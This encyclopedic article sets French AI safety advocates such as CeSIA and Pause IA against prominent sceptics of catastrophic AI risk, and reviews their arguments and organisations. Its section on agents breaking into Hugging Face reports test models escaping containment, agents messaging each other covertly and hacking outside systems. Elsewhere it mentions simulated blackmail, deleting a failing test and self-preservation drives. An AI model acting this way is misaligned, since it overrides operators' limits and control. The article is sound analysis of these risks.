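# French AI safety advocates and the national scepticism about catastrophic AI risk

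## Who disputed French scepticism about catastrophic AI risk

Since 2023 a small number of people in France have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Most of the country's best-known AI scientists, and most of the officials and commentators who spoke on the subject in 2023 and 2024, thought the idea was speculative and a distraction from real problems. Two organisations have led the dissent. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) teaches, does research and advises public bodies, while Pause IA campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Other dissenters have signed open letters without joining either organisation.

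Two international texts set off the argument in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. On 30 May dozens of specialists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction" from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Boyle, 2023, *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts*, AFP). The signatories included Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

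### The vocabulary of the dispute

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. The model behind ChatGPT writes code, translates and drafts letters, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The European Union's AI Act regulates such models under this name.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems, through misuse, accident or loss of control. An example of misuse would be a group using a model to help it design and release a lethal virus. Existential risk covers only human extinction or the permanent removal of humanity's control over its future. A virus that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential. French sceptics mostly responded to the claim about extinction, which is easier to dismiss than the claim about catastrophe.

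Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers and users intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to fix a failing software test and it deletes the test instead, that is a small alignment failure. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers its operators cannot reach.

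French policy documents use similar words for a different kind of risk. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report that a panel of fifteen experts delivered to the president, warns that the country could "risk losing control of our future", by which the panel meant economic decline and dependence on American and Chinese technology.

The word *sécurité* can also cause confusion. CeSIA translates the English "safety" as *sécurité* and "security" as *sûreté*, but French institutions do not follow that convention. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has *sécurité* in its full name, and the nuclear industry uses *sûreté* for preventing accidents. An official who hears of a "centre for the *sécurité* of AI" could reasonably expect its staff to protect computers from hackers.

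### What the sceptics held

Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of modern machine learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, supplied the most quoted phrase. At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he told the BBC that the idea of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) and Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* brought the phrase to a wider public.

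LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He argued that evolution gave humans that drive because they live in hierarchies, and that orangutans, which do not, lack it. People will set the goals of AI systems, he said, and nobody would be foolish enough to build in a desire for power. He also thought that large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, could not reason or plan beyond their training and were "not a path towards human-level intelligence". His argument about goals is much more important than his opinion of language models because, if correct, it would remove the danger even from machines much cleverer than people, while the limits of language models would only delay it.

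Some academics were sceptical for different reasons. The philosopher Andler (2023) told the World Policy Conference on 4 November 2023 that human intelligence does more than solve problems, and that he could not see how AI, as researchers then conceived it, could do anything but solve problems. He found the hypotheses about fully autonomous artificial thinkers implausible and possibly harmful, because they lead engineers to pursue a futile goal instead of building powerful and reliable assistants.

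Others objected that the extinction debate drew attention away from existing harms. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, a blog post published within weeks of the March letter, the French researcher Brette (2023) wrote, "Evil AI fantasies are an anthropomorphic distraction." He argued that autonomous entities made by humans already exist and already cause the harms that alarmed people were attributing to future machines. He did not claim to prove that the catastrophes they feared were impossible.

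A year later Besnier, Besse and Duquesne, a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist, made a fuller version of the case in the newspaper *La Croix*. Their article, *Intelligence artificielle*, listed the dangers they thought more pressing: discriminatory errors when algorithms help to decide on jobs, credit or medical care; decisions that nobody can explain; and the energy and water that training consumes. They wanted a political debate free of science-fiction myths. They also accused the industry of lobbying that had stripped the AI Act of part of its content, and made a complaint that AI safety campaigners could share, that society was spending billions without weighing the benefits and risks of a system before releasing it.

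Officials also worried that France would fall behind, and on that view a pause in AI development is itself dangerous. The government's Artificial Intelligence Commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Its co-chair, the economist Philippe Aghion, told members of parliament on 26 March 2024 that France was investing a third as much in AI as the United States in proportion to its economy, according to *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), a transcript from OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology. To show what happens to countries that refuse new technology, the commission cited imperial China, whose income per head was only 10 to 20 per cent below that of Britain or France in the middle of the seventeenth century but a tenth of theirs by 1900.

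At the same hearing Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired the office, asked for less science fiction and more action. He had just described fantasies of mass unemployment, the replacement of humans and miraculous growth, but did not mention extinction, so the remark does not show that he dismissed that risk. The members who later presented the office's own report on AI took a similar line. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, they preferred to understand AI rather than fear it, and quoted Marie Curie in support.

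The sceptics all dismissed catastrophic AI risk but agreed on little else. Besnier and his co-authors deplored the billions going into AI, while Aghion wanted to increase them. LeCun expected machines to reach human-level intelligence after a long period of work, while Andler doubted that the existing approach could get beyond problem-solving.

### Why "consensus" is a simplification

The panel's report, the nearest thing to an official French position in 2024, is less dismissive than its best-known line. Under the heading "Should we be afraid of AI?" the panel answered "No" and added that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity", a claim about the systems of early 2024. Two pages later it called a threat to humanity's existence hypothetical and said it might never materialise. The panel wrote that French policy could not be only about this threat, but that such prospects "call for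 vigilance". It recommended that France acquire the means to test the most advanced systems, as the advocates also wanted.

On the same pages, the panel described the declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear conflict, but its footnote cites the March letter, which made a different demand. The error suggests that the panel had not followed the warnings closely.

The public did not share the experts' confidence either. The panel cited an Ipsos survey from May and June 2023 in which 68 per cent of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development. The share was higher in the United States (74 per cent) and China (79 per cent). It is unclear from these figures whether respondents were thinking of extinction or of their jobs.

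Some French scientists dissented too. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, became CeSIA's scientific director in 2024. He also regularly visited the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that works on alignment. Alexandre Variengien, CeSIA's first head of research, had co-written a well-regarded paper on the inner workings of a language model. Neither was nearly as famous as LeCun, and French expert opinion looked like a consensus more because of that difference than because experts agreed.

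Scepticism persisted after it was no longer the dominant view. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), Laurence Devillers, a professor at the same university as Corruble, still described talk of superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in essentially all cognitive tasks) as marketing. LeCun has also kept to his position. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech trade fair he granted that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, but still denied that they lead to human-level intelligence.

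### The advocates and effective altruism

Part of the movement began among students. EffiSciences, an association that recruits students and young researchers to work on problems it considers important, began teaching AI safety in about 2022, before either of the 2023 texts. In a 2024 appeal on the funding platform Manifund, its organisers claimed to have reached more than 1,000 students and steered over 30 people towards careers in the field.

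CeSIA grew directly from this work. It dates its creation to March 2024, though the Manifund appeal gives May. At first it was not a separate legal entity, so donors gave to EffiSciences. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who had coordinated most of that association's AI activities, became executive director. CeSIA had eight employees by the end of its first year and mainly addressed students, officials and other experts.

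Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, addresses the general public and protests in the street. It makes the blunter demand that states agree by treaty to stop developing the most advanced models until their safety can be shown.

The individual signatories are harder to describe as a group, because signing a letter only showed that a person supported one text at the time, and some people who wanted a pause had no interest in joining a campaign. The signatories' names mattered because both organisations were young and needed scientific credibility. CeSIA, for example, published a newspaper article with the support of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning.

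Critics have paid particular attention to the link with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and calculation, where their money and careers will do the most good. It took shape among philosophers in Oxford around 2010 and at first focused mainly on global poverty. Many of its members later concluded that preventing human extinction should come first, because the lives of all future generations depend on it. The movement's donors became important funders of AI safety.

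The connection is documented in France. Florent Berthet co-founded the movement's French association before running EffiSciences and then becoming CeSIA's head of operations. CeSIA's published list of funders includes Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, both from the same milieu.

Pajot (2024) makes the most developed French criticism in *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for Ifri, a leading foreign-policy institute in Paris. He describes effective altruism as a Silicon Valley movement with great influence in Washington, and connects it with "tescrealism", a critics' label for a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, that expect human-level AI. He argues that talk of extinction distracts regulators from taxation, regulation and the social effects of AI, and that companies calling for strict licences or a moratorium may hope to slow their rivals. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025),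 dated 11 February, the second day of the Paris summit on AI, likewise traced the March letter's fears to a "mythology" of superintelligence that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had been spreading since the 1990s.

Pajot's evidence of lobbying concerns American rather than French organisations, and his complaint of incoherence is about Altman and Elon Musk, who warned of a technology they were racing to build. CeSIA sells no AI model, and no AI company appears among the funders it names, though one of its advisers worked at the AI developer Anthropic. The charge about attention applies better to the French groups. An organisation with eight employees and donors who care about extinction will give priority to that risk. CeSIA's founders knew of this danger, and wrote in the Manifund appeal that they saw signs in France of the rift between AI ethics and AI safety. The genealogy traces the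 origins of an idea but does not settle whether it is true.

### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a pause.
- **30 May 2023:** Researchers and company heads sign the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **June 2023:** LeCun, in Paris, rejects the existential threat as "preposterously ridiculous".
- **September 2023:** The French prime minister sets up the Artificial Intelligence Commission.
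- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **March 2024:** The Commission delivers its report to the president; CeSIA begins work.
- **May 2024:** South Korea hosts the second summit, in Seoul.
- **June 2024:** Ifri publishes Pajot's study of the rival stories that people tell about AI.
- **Late 2024:** Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin present parliament's report on AI, with 18 recommendations.
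- **Early 2025:** The government creates INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and safety.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **September 2025:** CeSIA and partner organisations launch an international call for "red lines", prohibitions on AI that all states would accept.
- **November 2025:** Devillers describes talk of superintelligence as marketing.
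- **2026:** LeCun repeats at VivaTech that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence.

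## The arguments put to French audiences and the sceptics' replies

The advocates' case rests on five premises, and a sceptic can reject it by denying any one of them. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, CeSIA's executive director, touched on all five in a November 2024 interview with the engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Maxime Fournes, the AI engineer who founded Pause IA, argues more bluntly from much the same premises.

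### The five premises

AI capabilities are rising fast, and the arrival of agents concerned Ségerie most. A tool such as the first ChatGPT responds to requests, whereas an agent receives an objective, breaks it into tasks and carries them out one by one, with its own access to the internet and to the computer it runs on. Ségerie thought such systems were getting close to doing anything a person can do with a computer. In *Risks*, a chapter of CeSIA's English-language textbook, Grey and Segerie (2024) expect progress to continue because of trends in computing power, data, algorithms and the software that developers build around existing models. Fournes told La Tribune in May 2024 that the Artificial Intelligence Commission's call for massive investment was dangerous because the panel had ignored the speed of progress, particularly in agents. The newspaper's reporter remarked that agents were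 still in their infancy.

Developers cannot reliably specify what a model will pursue, or check it afterwards. They give the model something to maximise, and it sometimes does so in a way that violates human values. Inspecting the model does not reveal the problem, because it consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Ségerie called the result a black box, as did Fournes in Berruyer's interview *L'IA nous échappe*. The interview also included the warning that the use of AI spreads even as people understand it less. Advocates and sceptics come closest to agreeing on this premise, since Besnier and colleagues, who dismiss talk of machines taking over, also call the algorithms black boxes.

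Competition makes AI companies less cautious, because a company that stops to run tests while its rivals carry on will lose ground. One careful laboratory is therefore not enough. Ségerie described a fierce race among companies and states to build the most powerful systems. He approved of the policies under which several large developers rate their models on four dangerous capabilities (cyberattack, autonomy, biological risk and manipulation) and hold back a model that scores too high until they can control it. But the companies had adopted these policies voluntarily, and he wanted the law to impose them.

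Some of the resulting harm would be irreversible. Unlike a faulty chatbot, an engineered virus cannot be withdrawn once it is spreading. Ségerie's other example was an AI system able to copy itself indefinitely, which might become impossible to control. Fournes speaks of warning people before "un point de non-retour".

Ségerie argued that uncertainty about the future of AI was itself a reason to define red lines, and he named three: systems that can carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own, systems that significantly raise the risk of a pandemic, and systems that can replicate themselves. Waiting for proof makes sense when people can learn from a first accident, but he thought they could not in these cases. The argument for acting before there is proof depends on values as well as facts, because two people who agree on all the evidence may still disagree about how much to give up to avoid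 an unlikely disaster.

The longest step in the argument is from a model with an unintended goal to a catastrophe. In *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer?*, the Québec blogger Blanc (2026) tries to take a middle position. She lists four conditions for extinction: a truly autonomous general intelligence, goals that persist over time, the ability to act on a large scale in the physical world, and the simultaneous failure of every layer of control. She multiplies the uncertainties and concludes that the risk is real but extinction is far from inevitable. If each condition had an even chance, the product would be about 6 per cent. But multiplying assumes that the conditions are independent, and they probably are not, because a system clever enough to meet the first three would also be better at defeating the controls.

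### CeSIA's three kinds of risk

CeSIA sorts risks by their cause, into malicious use, alignment problems and systemic risks.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Ségerie began with cyberattacks. Google had just announced a system that could find "zero-days", software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first. In *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, still thought it too early to say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

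In a more alarming example, Ségerie cited an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 38 laboratories to synthesise the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 did so without enquiring further. The experiment exposed a weak safeguard but did not test an AI model. The argument also needs evidence that a model can help someone choose a lethal sequence and turn it into a working virus. Ségerie pointed out that AI had already made certain molecules more dangerous, and said it might make artificial pandemics possible in the future. He also mentioned armed robots on sale for a few thousand euros and sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) circulating in South Korea.

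Alignment problems arise from the system itself. Ségerie gave two examples from Microsoft. Bing Chat, released in response to ChatGPT, insulted and threatened its users. An earlier chatbot, Tay, turned misogynistic, racist and pro-Nazi on Twitter, which he explained as a strategy for getting a reaction from its followers. Tay is the weaker example because users had set out to provoke it, which looks more like malicious use.

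Systemic risks are the hardest to picture, and Ségerie gave no example of them in the interview. Grey and Segerie define them as risks that emerge when AI interacts with political, social and economic incentives and no single party is liable. A good example comes from the sceptics Besnier and colleagues, who describe how finance adopted algorithms that trade within microseconds. This made markets more liquid but also pushed investors towards the short term, which harmed companies. Nobody intended that outcome or is accountable for it. Fournes uses the same French term, *risques systémiques*, more loosely, for dangers to cybersecurity, the army and finance.

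Classifying risks by cause gives little indication of their severity, so a deepfake and a pandemic can both count as malicious use. The textbook therefore adds a scale that separates catastrophic harm from existential harm. The two schemes are easy to confuse in speech, and a listener who hears about deepfakes and extinction in the same talk may take evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

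### An aeroplane with a 14 per cent risk of an accident

At Pause IA's first protest in Paris, in May 2024, 18-year-old mathematics student Salim Boujaddi held up a placard urging people to stop AI because they would not board a flight with a 14 per cent risk of an accident, La Tribune reported.

The number most likely comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking of estimates of the danger, gives a 2023 average for machine-learning researchers and a median between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Blanc reports a sample of 2,778 researchers and a median of about 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

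A mean of 14 and a median of 5 can come from the same answers. If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 70 per cent, the total is 140 and the mean is 14. The median is 5, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. Seven of the researchers answered 10 per cent or less, and the three highest answers pull the mean up. Without the answer of 70, the mean falls below 8 while the median stays at 5.

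Both figures are correct. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried researchers' estimates are. But a reader of the placard would naturally assume that researchers in general put the risk near 14 per cent, when most put it lower.

The choice matters less than it seems, because nobody would board an aeroplane with a 5 per cent risk of an accident either. Blanc makes the same point about a bridge with one chance in twenty of collapsing. As the comparison shows, a small probability can be decisive when the loss is total. Passengers also have to rely on engineers, since they cannot inspect the engines themselves.

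The comparison between the survey figure and the risk of a flight fails because the two numbers measure different things. An airline's accident rate comes from counting accidents among millions of flights, while the survey figure is an average of opinions about something that has never happened. The researchers were also judging the future of a technology, whereas a flight is over in hours. Finally, the risk of a flight is more or less settled when the passenger boards, but the risk from AI depends on precautions that people have yet to take or neglect.

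The two choices also differ, because a passenger who stays at home is safe and loses only a trip, whereas a society that halts AI gives up possible benefits such as new medicines. Accepting a serious risk can be reasonable when the alternative is worse, as it is for a patient whose illness is more dangerous than the operation. But the comparison also makes the developers look better than they should, since passengers choose to fly and most people have no say in whether a laboratory builds a more powerful model.

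The aeroplane comparison is still used, but with a newer figure. On 21 September 2026 Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates PauseAI in Belgium, told a rally outside the European Parliament that nobody would board an aeroplane with one chance in ten of exploding in flight. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, he was referring to an estimate from within Anthropic that the risk of AI annihilating humanity exceeds 10 per cent. Researchers at the company had just made their fears public. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The new figure is more recent, but it comes from people at a single company, whereas the older one came from a survey of thousands.

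### "The probabilities have no empirical basis"

Pause IA's ranking collects estimates of p(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse. LeCun gives the lowest, below the risk of an asteroid strike, and Roman Yampolskiy, who specialises in AI safety, gives the highest. Although the title refers to scientists, the list also includes Elon Musk, the founder of a cryptocurrency and a former head of the American competition authority. Joep Meindertsma, the Dutch founder of PauseAI, puts the probability at 40 per cent. He assigns the remaining 60 per cent to the possibility that the world pauses, so his estimate depends partly on how likely he thinks his own movement is to succeed.

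Pause IA warns readers that the people in the ranking define p(doom) in different ways and disagree about when a catastrophe might come. The definition can make a large difference, since specialists in one study the ranking cites put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 per cent and the risk of a catastrophe at 12 per cent. Another entry averages the views of 44 AI safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried.

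The sceptics' more basic objection is that these probabilities are not based on data. An insurer can price the risk of car accidents because it has records of a great many. Nobody has a record of worlds that built superintelligence, so nobody can calculate how often such worlds end badly. On this view, people who put the risk at 5 per cent or 50 per cent are only expressing a mood. The recent estimates of Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped to invent the technique that made chatbots usable, give the sceptics some support. Blanc (2026) follows them over two months in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)*. In September Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. In mid-November he thought the one-year figure was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. He has also spoken of one chance in two, but only if the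 laboratories race ahead without outside control, so that figure is not comparable with the 15 per cent. Christiano himself calls these numbers subjective judgements.

Advocates can reply that governments must still decide what to do, even without an estimate of the risk. A government that lets development continue is acting as though the risk were acceptable. Low estimates are also no better founded than high ones. In November 2026, Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, put the probability of an existential catastrophe "near zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) pointed out that this was a personal assessment. Ségerie's argument for red lines doesn't need a number, because it starts from the uncertainty about the risk.

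That defence calls for precaution whatever the probability, so it gives a government no way to decide how much to spend or when to stop. It can also support the opposite conclusion, since French officials feared the irreversible loss of an industry. The objection succeeds against the placard, on which Boujaddi had presented a set of opinions as an accident rate. It is much weaker against a demand for tests, which would be worth paying for at almost any estimate on Pause IA's list except LeCun's.

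In November 2026, Fournes put the chance of a major AI-linked cyber disaster within a year at about 50 per cent if nobody intervenes, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı*. The article gives no calculation behind the figure, and checking the forecast would require an agreed definition of "major".

### "These systems are not intelligent"

Besnier and colleagues think the term "artificial intelligence" has distorted discussion since the 1950s. They say the algorithms simulate some mental functions, and surpass people at a few of them, by tracking the strongest statistical relations in old data and neglecting the rest. They consider the systems unreliable at predicting human behaviour, and what the systems do very different from human conversation, in which people understand one another partly through their bodies. Together with Andler's view that AI only solves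 problems and LeCun's view that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, this makes a serious objection that taking over requires purposes and a statistical machine has none of its own.

The advocates reply that their argument never depended on human-like intelligence. A system that is good at reaching an objective can do harm without understanding anything if the objective is slightly wrong. Besnier and his co-authors grant that machines surpass people at some functions, and that is enough to create a danger if those functions include dangerous ones, such as finding flaws in software. Blanc sets out the answer to LeCun, which is instrumental convergence, an idea from the researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Almost any objective gives an agent a reason to keep existing, because it cannot reach the objective once it is switched off, so a system can act as if it had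 a survival instinct even if nobody built one in.

A sceptic can answer that this argument describes an ideal agent with one stable goal and long-range plans, and that Bing Chat, which threatened its users but took no action against them, was not such an agent. In Anthropic's 2025 tests a model did attempt blackmail, but in simulated situations, and Blanc noted that there were no cases in real use. The remaining disagreement is whether real systems will come to resemble the ideal agent. Evidence can settle that question, and the answer hardly depends on whether the systems are called "intelligent".

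### "Extinction talk is marketing by the laboratories"

A company that warns its product could destroy humanity is also advertising the product's power. Pajot argues more broadly that the enthusiasts and the alarmists both come from Silicon Valley, and that many of them share the aim of building AI as capable as a human brain. He thinks many of the industry's leaders want above all to keep developing the sector. According to Clubic, Mistral AI, the leading French developer of AI models, made a similar charge in September 2026, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

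In the poll that Clubic reported, 49.2 per cent of French respondents thought that laboratory staff who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while 25.4 per cent thought the warnings were a marketing ploy. Respondents can only guess at motives, so the employees' conduct is better evidence. More than 1,200 employees of American laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking for a slowdown, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, neither of which has an obvious marketing purpose.

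The sceptics can still reply that sincere people may serve a commercial interest without meaning to. If the law required expensive tests, OpenAI could afford them more easily than a start-up in Paris could. But Mistral has a commercial interest too, since it sells competing models and would face the same rules. Suspicion of motives is a good reason to want evidence that no company controls, but it does not show that the danger is unreal.

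### "It diverts attention from present harm"

Besnier and colleagues argue that people will become like machines before machines become like people, as they impoverish their language to deal with automated services. They note that London taxi drivers who navigate by map have a more developed hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, than drivers who rely on satellite navigation. They welcome the AI Act's ban on automatically reading emotions at work, which they consider unreliable surveillance, but complain that the law ignores environmental damage. Blanc adds the loss of work to these concerns, since work gives people identity and pride as well as income. Margaret Mitchell, then head of ethics at Hugging Face, told La Tribune that too much emphasis on long-term risks plays down what AI is already doing, such as amplifying discrimination. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment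 provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) reaches a similar position, suggesting that the most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation and social division.

The protesters in Paris gave two different replies. Antonin, a first-year engineering student, said AI would worsen all of society's existing problems, so the two concerns belong together. Gilles Bréda, a musician who helped start Pause IA, said discrimination seemed to him less catastrophic than an imminent cyberattack or bioterrorism. Bréda's answer is more candid and partly supports Mitchell's point, because a movement that ranks discrimination below those threats will spend less time on it.

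Antonin's reply works well for some remedies. Besnier and his co-authors want somebody to weigh benefits against risks before a system goes into use, and CeSIA wants tests at the same stage. But none of the four capabilities in the policies Ségerie praised concerns discrimination, job losses or water consumption. A regulator could test for all four without learning anything about the harms that worry the sceptics. Whether concern about extinction has reduced action on those harms is an empirical question, but both sides argue it mostly from impressions.

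### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models in what it had described as a highly isolated environment. Satter reported in *OpenAI affirme que des modèles d'IA se sont déchaînés lors de tests* that the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to achieve the test's objective. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, later estimated that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Exame, METR cautioned that some activity had not been recorded and that the investigators had used other AI agents to go through the logs.

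At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *CEO da Hugging Face pede que OpenAI assuma responsabilidade por ciberataque*. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging more than 80 losses of control during tests. Blanc notes that no court has yet examined the allegation.

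The incident most weakens the objection about intelligence. Whatever these systems understand, they pursued an objective through a long series of real-world obstacles, by means their developers had not intended. The incident also weakens LeCun's argument about drives. Nobody had given the agents a drive to seize other people's servers, and they broke into them because it helped with the test. This is a limited form of what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agents' aim was to do well in an evaluation, not to survive or gain power.

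The second premise, that developers cannot verify what their models are doing, has stronger support. *Hack de Hugging Face* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise what had happened. But *OpenAI attaque Hugging Face sans faire exprès* (Oliver, 2026) quotes a passage from the magazine L'Usine digitale that blames an experimental set-up too weak for the abilities it was testing, rather than a model that had escaped control in the proper sense. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The advocates could answer that a company misjudging its own containment is exactly what they fear. However, they would have to show that competition caused the mistake to count the episode as evidence for their third premise.

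The incident makes it hard to maintain that the laboratories invented the danger as marketing, because the victim was another company, which had reported the intrusion before OpenAI identified itself as the source. The laboratories may still have exaggerated the danger. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA* (Manach, 2026) argues that the people OpenAI asked to analyse the attack had no expertise in cybersecurity but were already convinced that AI might wipe out some or all of humanity. By contrast, Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, told Satter that AI systems were now as powerful as elite human hackers. His company sells security based on AI agents, so he is not neutral.

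The break-in does not answer the objection about probability because, as Exame observes, a single incident does not show how often catastrophes would occur. Delangue, whose company was the victim, still put the existential risk near zero four months later. The break-in does not support the fourth premise either, because the damage was limited. Bénin Web TV's *À l'ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA* reports that the intrusion affected five datasets connected with the test and altered none of the platform's other models or datasets.

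The incident also does not answer the complaint that catastrophic risk draws attention away from other harms. On 23 September, at France's initiative, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on systems that might escape human control, and Delangue presented the break-in as a concrete case. A critic such as Mitchell could accept every detail of his account and still object that the Council should hear about discrimination too.

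## CeSIA: teaching, research and expert advice

CeSIA began work in 2024, when it had no incident like the Hugging Face break-in to cite. Its founders wanted scientists and officials who thought the danger was science fiction to listen to them, so they decided to talk mainly about failures already demonstrated. CeSIA says it generally avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. It started with teaching, added technical research, and used both to gain access to policymakers.

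### People and money

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie's training was conventional for a French engineer. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied at the École nationale des ponts et chaussées and took the MVA master's degree in mathematics and machine learning at the École normale supérieure (ENS) Paris-Saclay. He then worked on brain imaging as an intern at Inria, the national computer science institute, and was chief technology officer of a start-up before he took charge of AI safety at EffiSciences in 2022. Alexandre Variengien, the co-founder who became head of research, had learned AI safety abroad at two specialist organisations, Redwood Research in California and Conjecture in London.

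In the Manifund appeal, the founders budgeted $338,000 for the first twelve months, of which they had already raised $150,000. Salaries would take $212,000, or about $35,000 for each of six full-time equivalents. They set aside $74,000 for programmes, mostly research grants and internships, and $52,000 for offices, computing and other general costs. Ségerie describes a team of seven in 2026, one fewer than at the end of the first year.

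CeSIA's main donors include Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a Swedish foundation that it does not name. No French foundation, company or ministry appears on the list.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked on the appeal's page why such a small group was attempting advocacy, research and teaching at once. Florent Berthet, the head of operations, agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work, but wanted to try several approaches before dropping any. He also argued that the activities supported one another. The courses brought in volunteers, of whom there were more than fifteen, and public institutions that wanted technical expertise were willing to meet the people who had it.

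CeSIA has since moved towards policy. Ségerie now divides its work into French, European and international tracks, and the international track is the campaign for red lines. *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a CeSIA recruitment notice from May 2026, advertised for a head of policy analysis, a head of communications and an operations associate, but no researcher. CeSIA's goal for the following eighteen months was to help replace the AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones.

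### The ML4Good training camps

ML4Good is older than CeSIA. Ségerie designed the curriculum at EffiSciences in 2022 and led the first camps in France, each a ten-day course in machine learning and alignment. Other groups then copied the format. CeSIA said the camp had been repeated more than ten times by the end of 2024, and Ségerie now counts more than twenty repeats, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere. According to CeSIA, participants in a July 2024 camp in Brazil went on to start or revive four local AI safety groups.

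The camps became a separate organisation and attracted more money than CeSIA had planned to spend. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker close to effective altruism, recommended €53,000 for a single camp in Germany (*Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp*, 2024), or €2,650 per person if that covered the whole cost for twenty people. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) announced a further £114,504. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. At about $477,000 a year, it was larger than CeSIA's first budget. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme has also paid for some camps.

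ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day camps for groups of about twenty people, with free teaching, food and lodging. The camps are taught entirely in English. ML4Good has added a governance and strategy track to its technical one. Three of the four European camps it announced for September and October 2026 were in France.

The organisers judge the camps by what participants do afterwards. ML4Good lists former participants at the British AI safety institute, the European Commission and CeSIA, and Ségerie adds Mistral AI. He also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, whereas the figure in the 2024 appeal was just over thirty. He does not break down the newer figure. Twenty camps of twenty people would have trained about 400 people, so for his figure to be right, either a large share of them changed career or many of the professionals came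 through the university courses.

He reports that 98 per cent of participants would recommend the camps. But ML4Good looks for applicants who want to work on AI safety and have already taken a course or read widely about it, and such people are likely to enjoy a free week studying it. The camps give training and contacts to people who are already concerned, so they are a poor test of whether CeSIA can persuade unconcerned French scientists.

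### The university courses and the textbook

The university courses are a better test, because students can choose them as part of a degree without already being worried about AI. Since 2022 Ségerie has taught a course he calls the Turing Seminar at the ENS on rue d'Ulm in Paris and in the MVA master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. Both schools are small and highly selective. CeSIA considers the MVA the country's most prestigious AI degree and says most French talent in the field passes through it. That presumably includes many future employees of the laboratories CeSIA hopes to influence.

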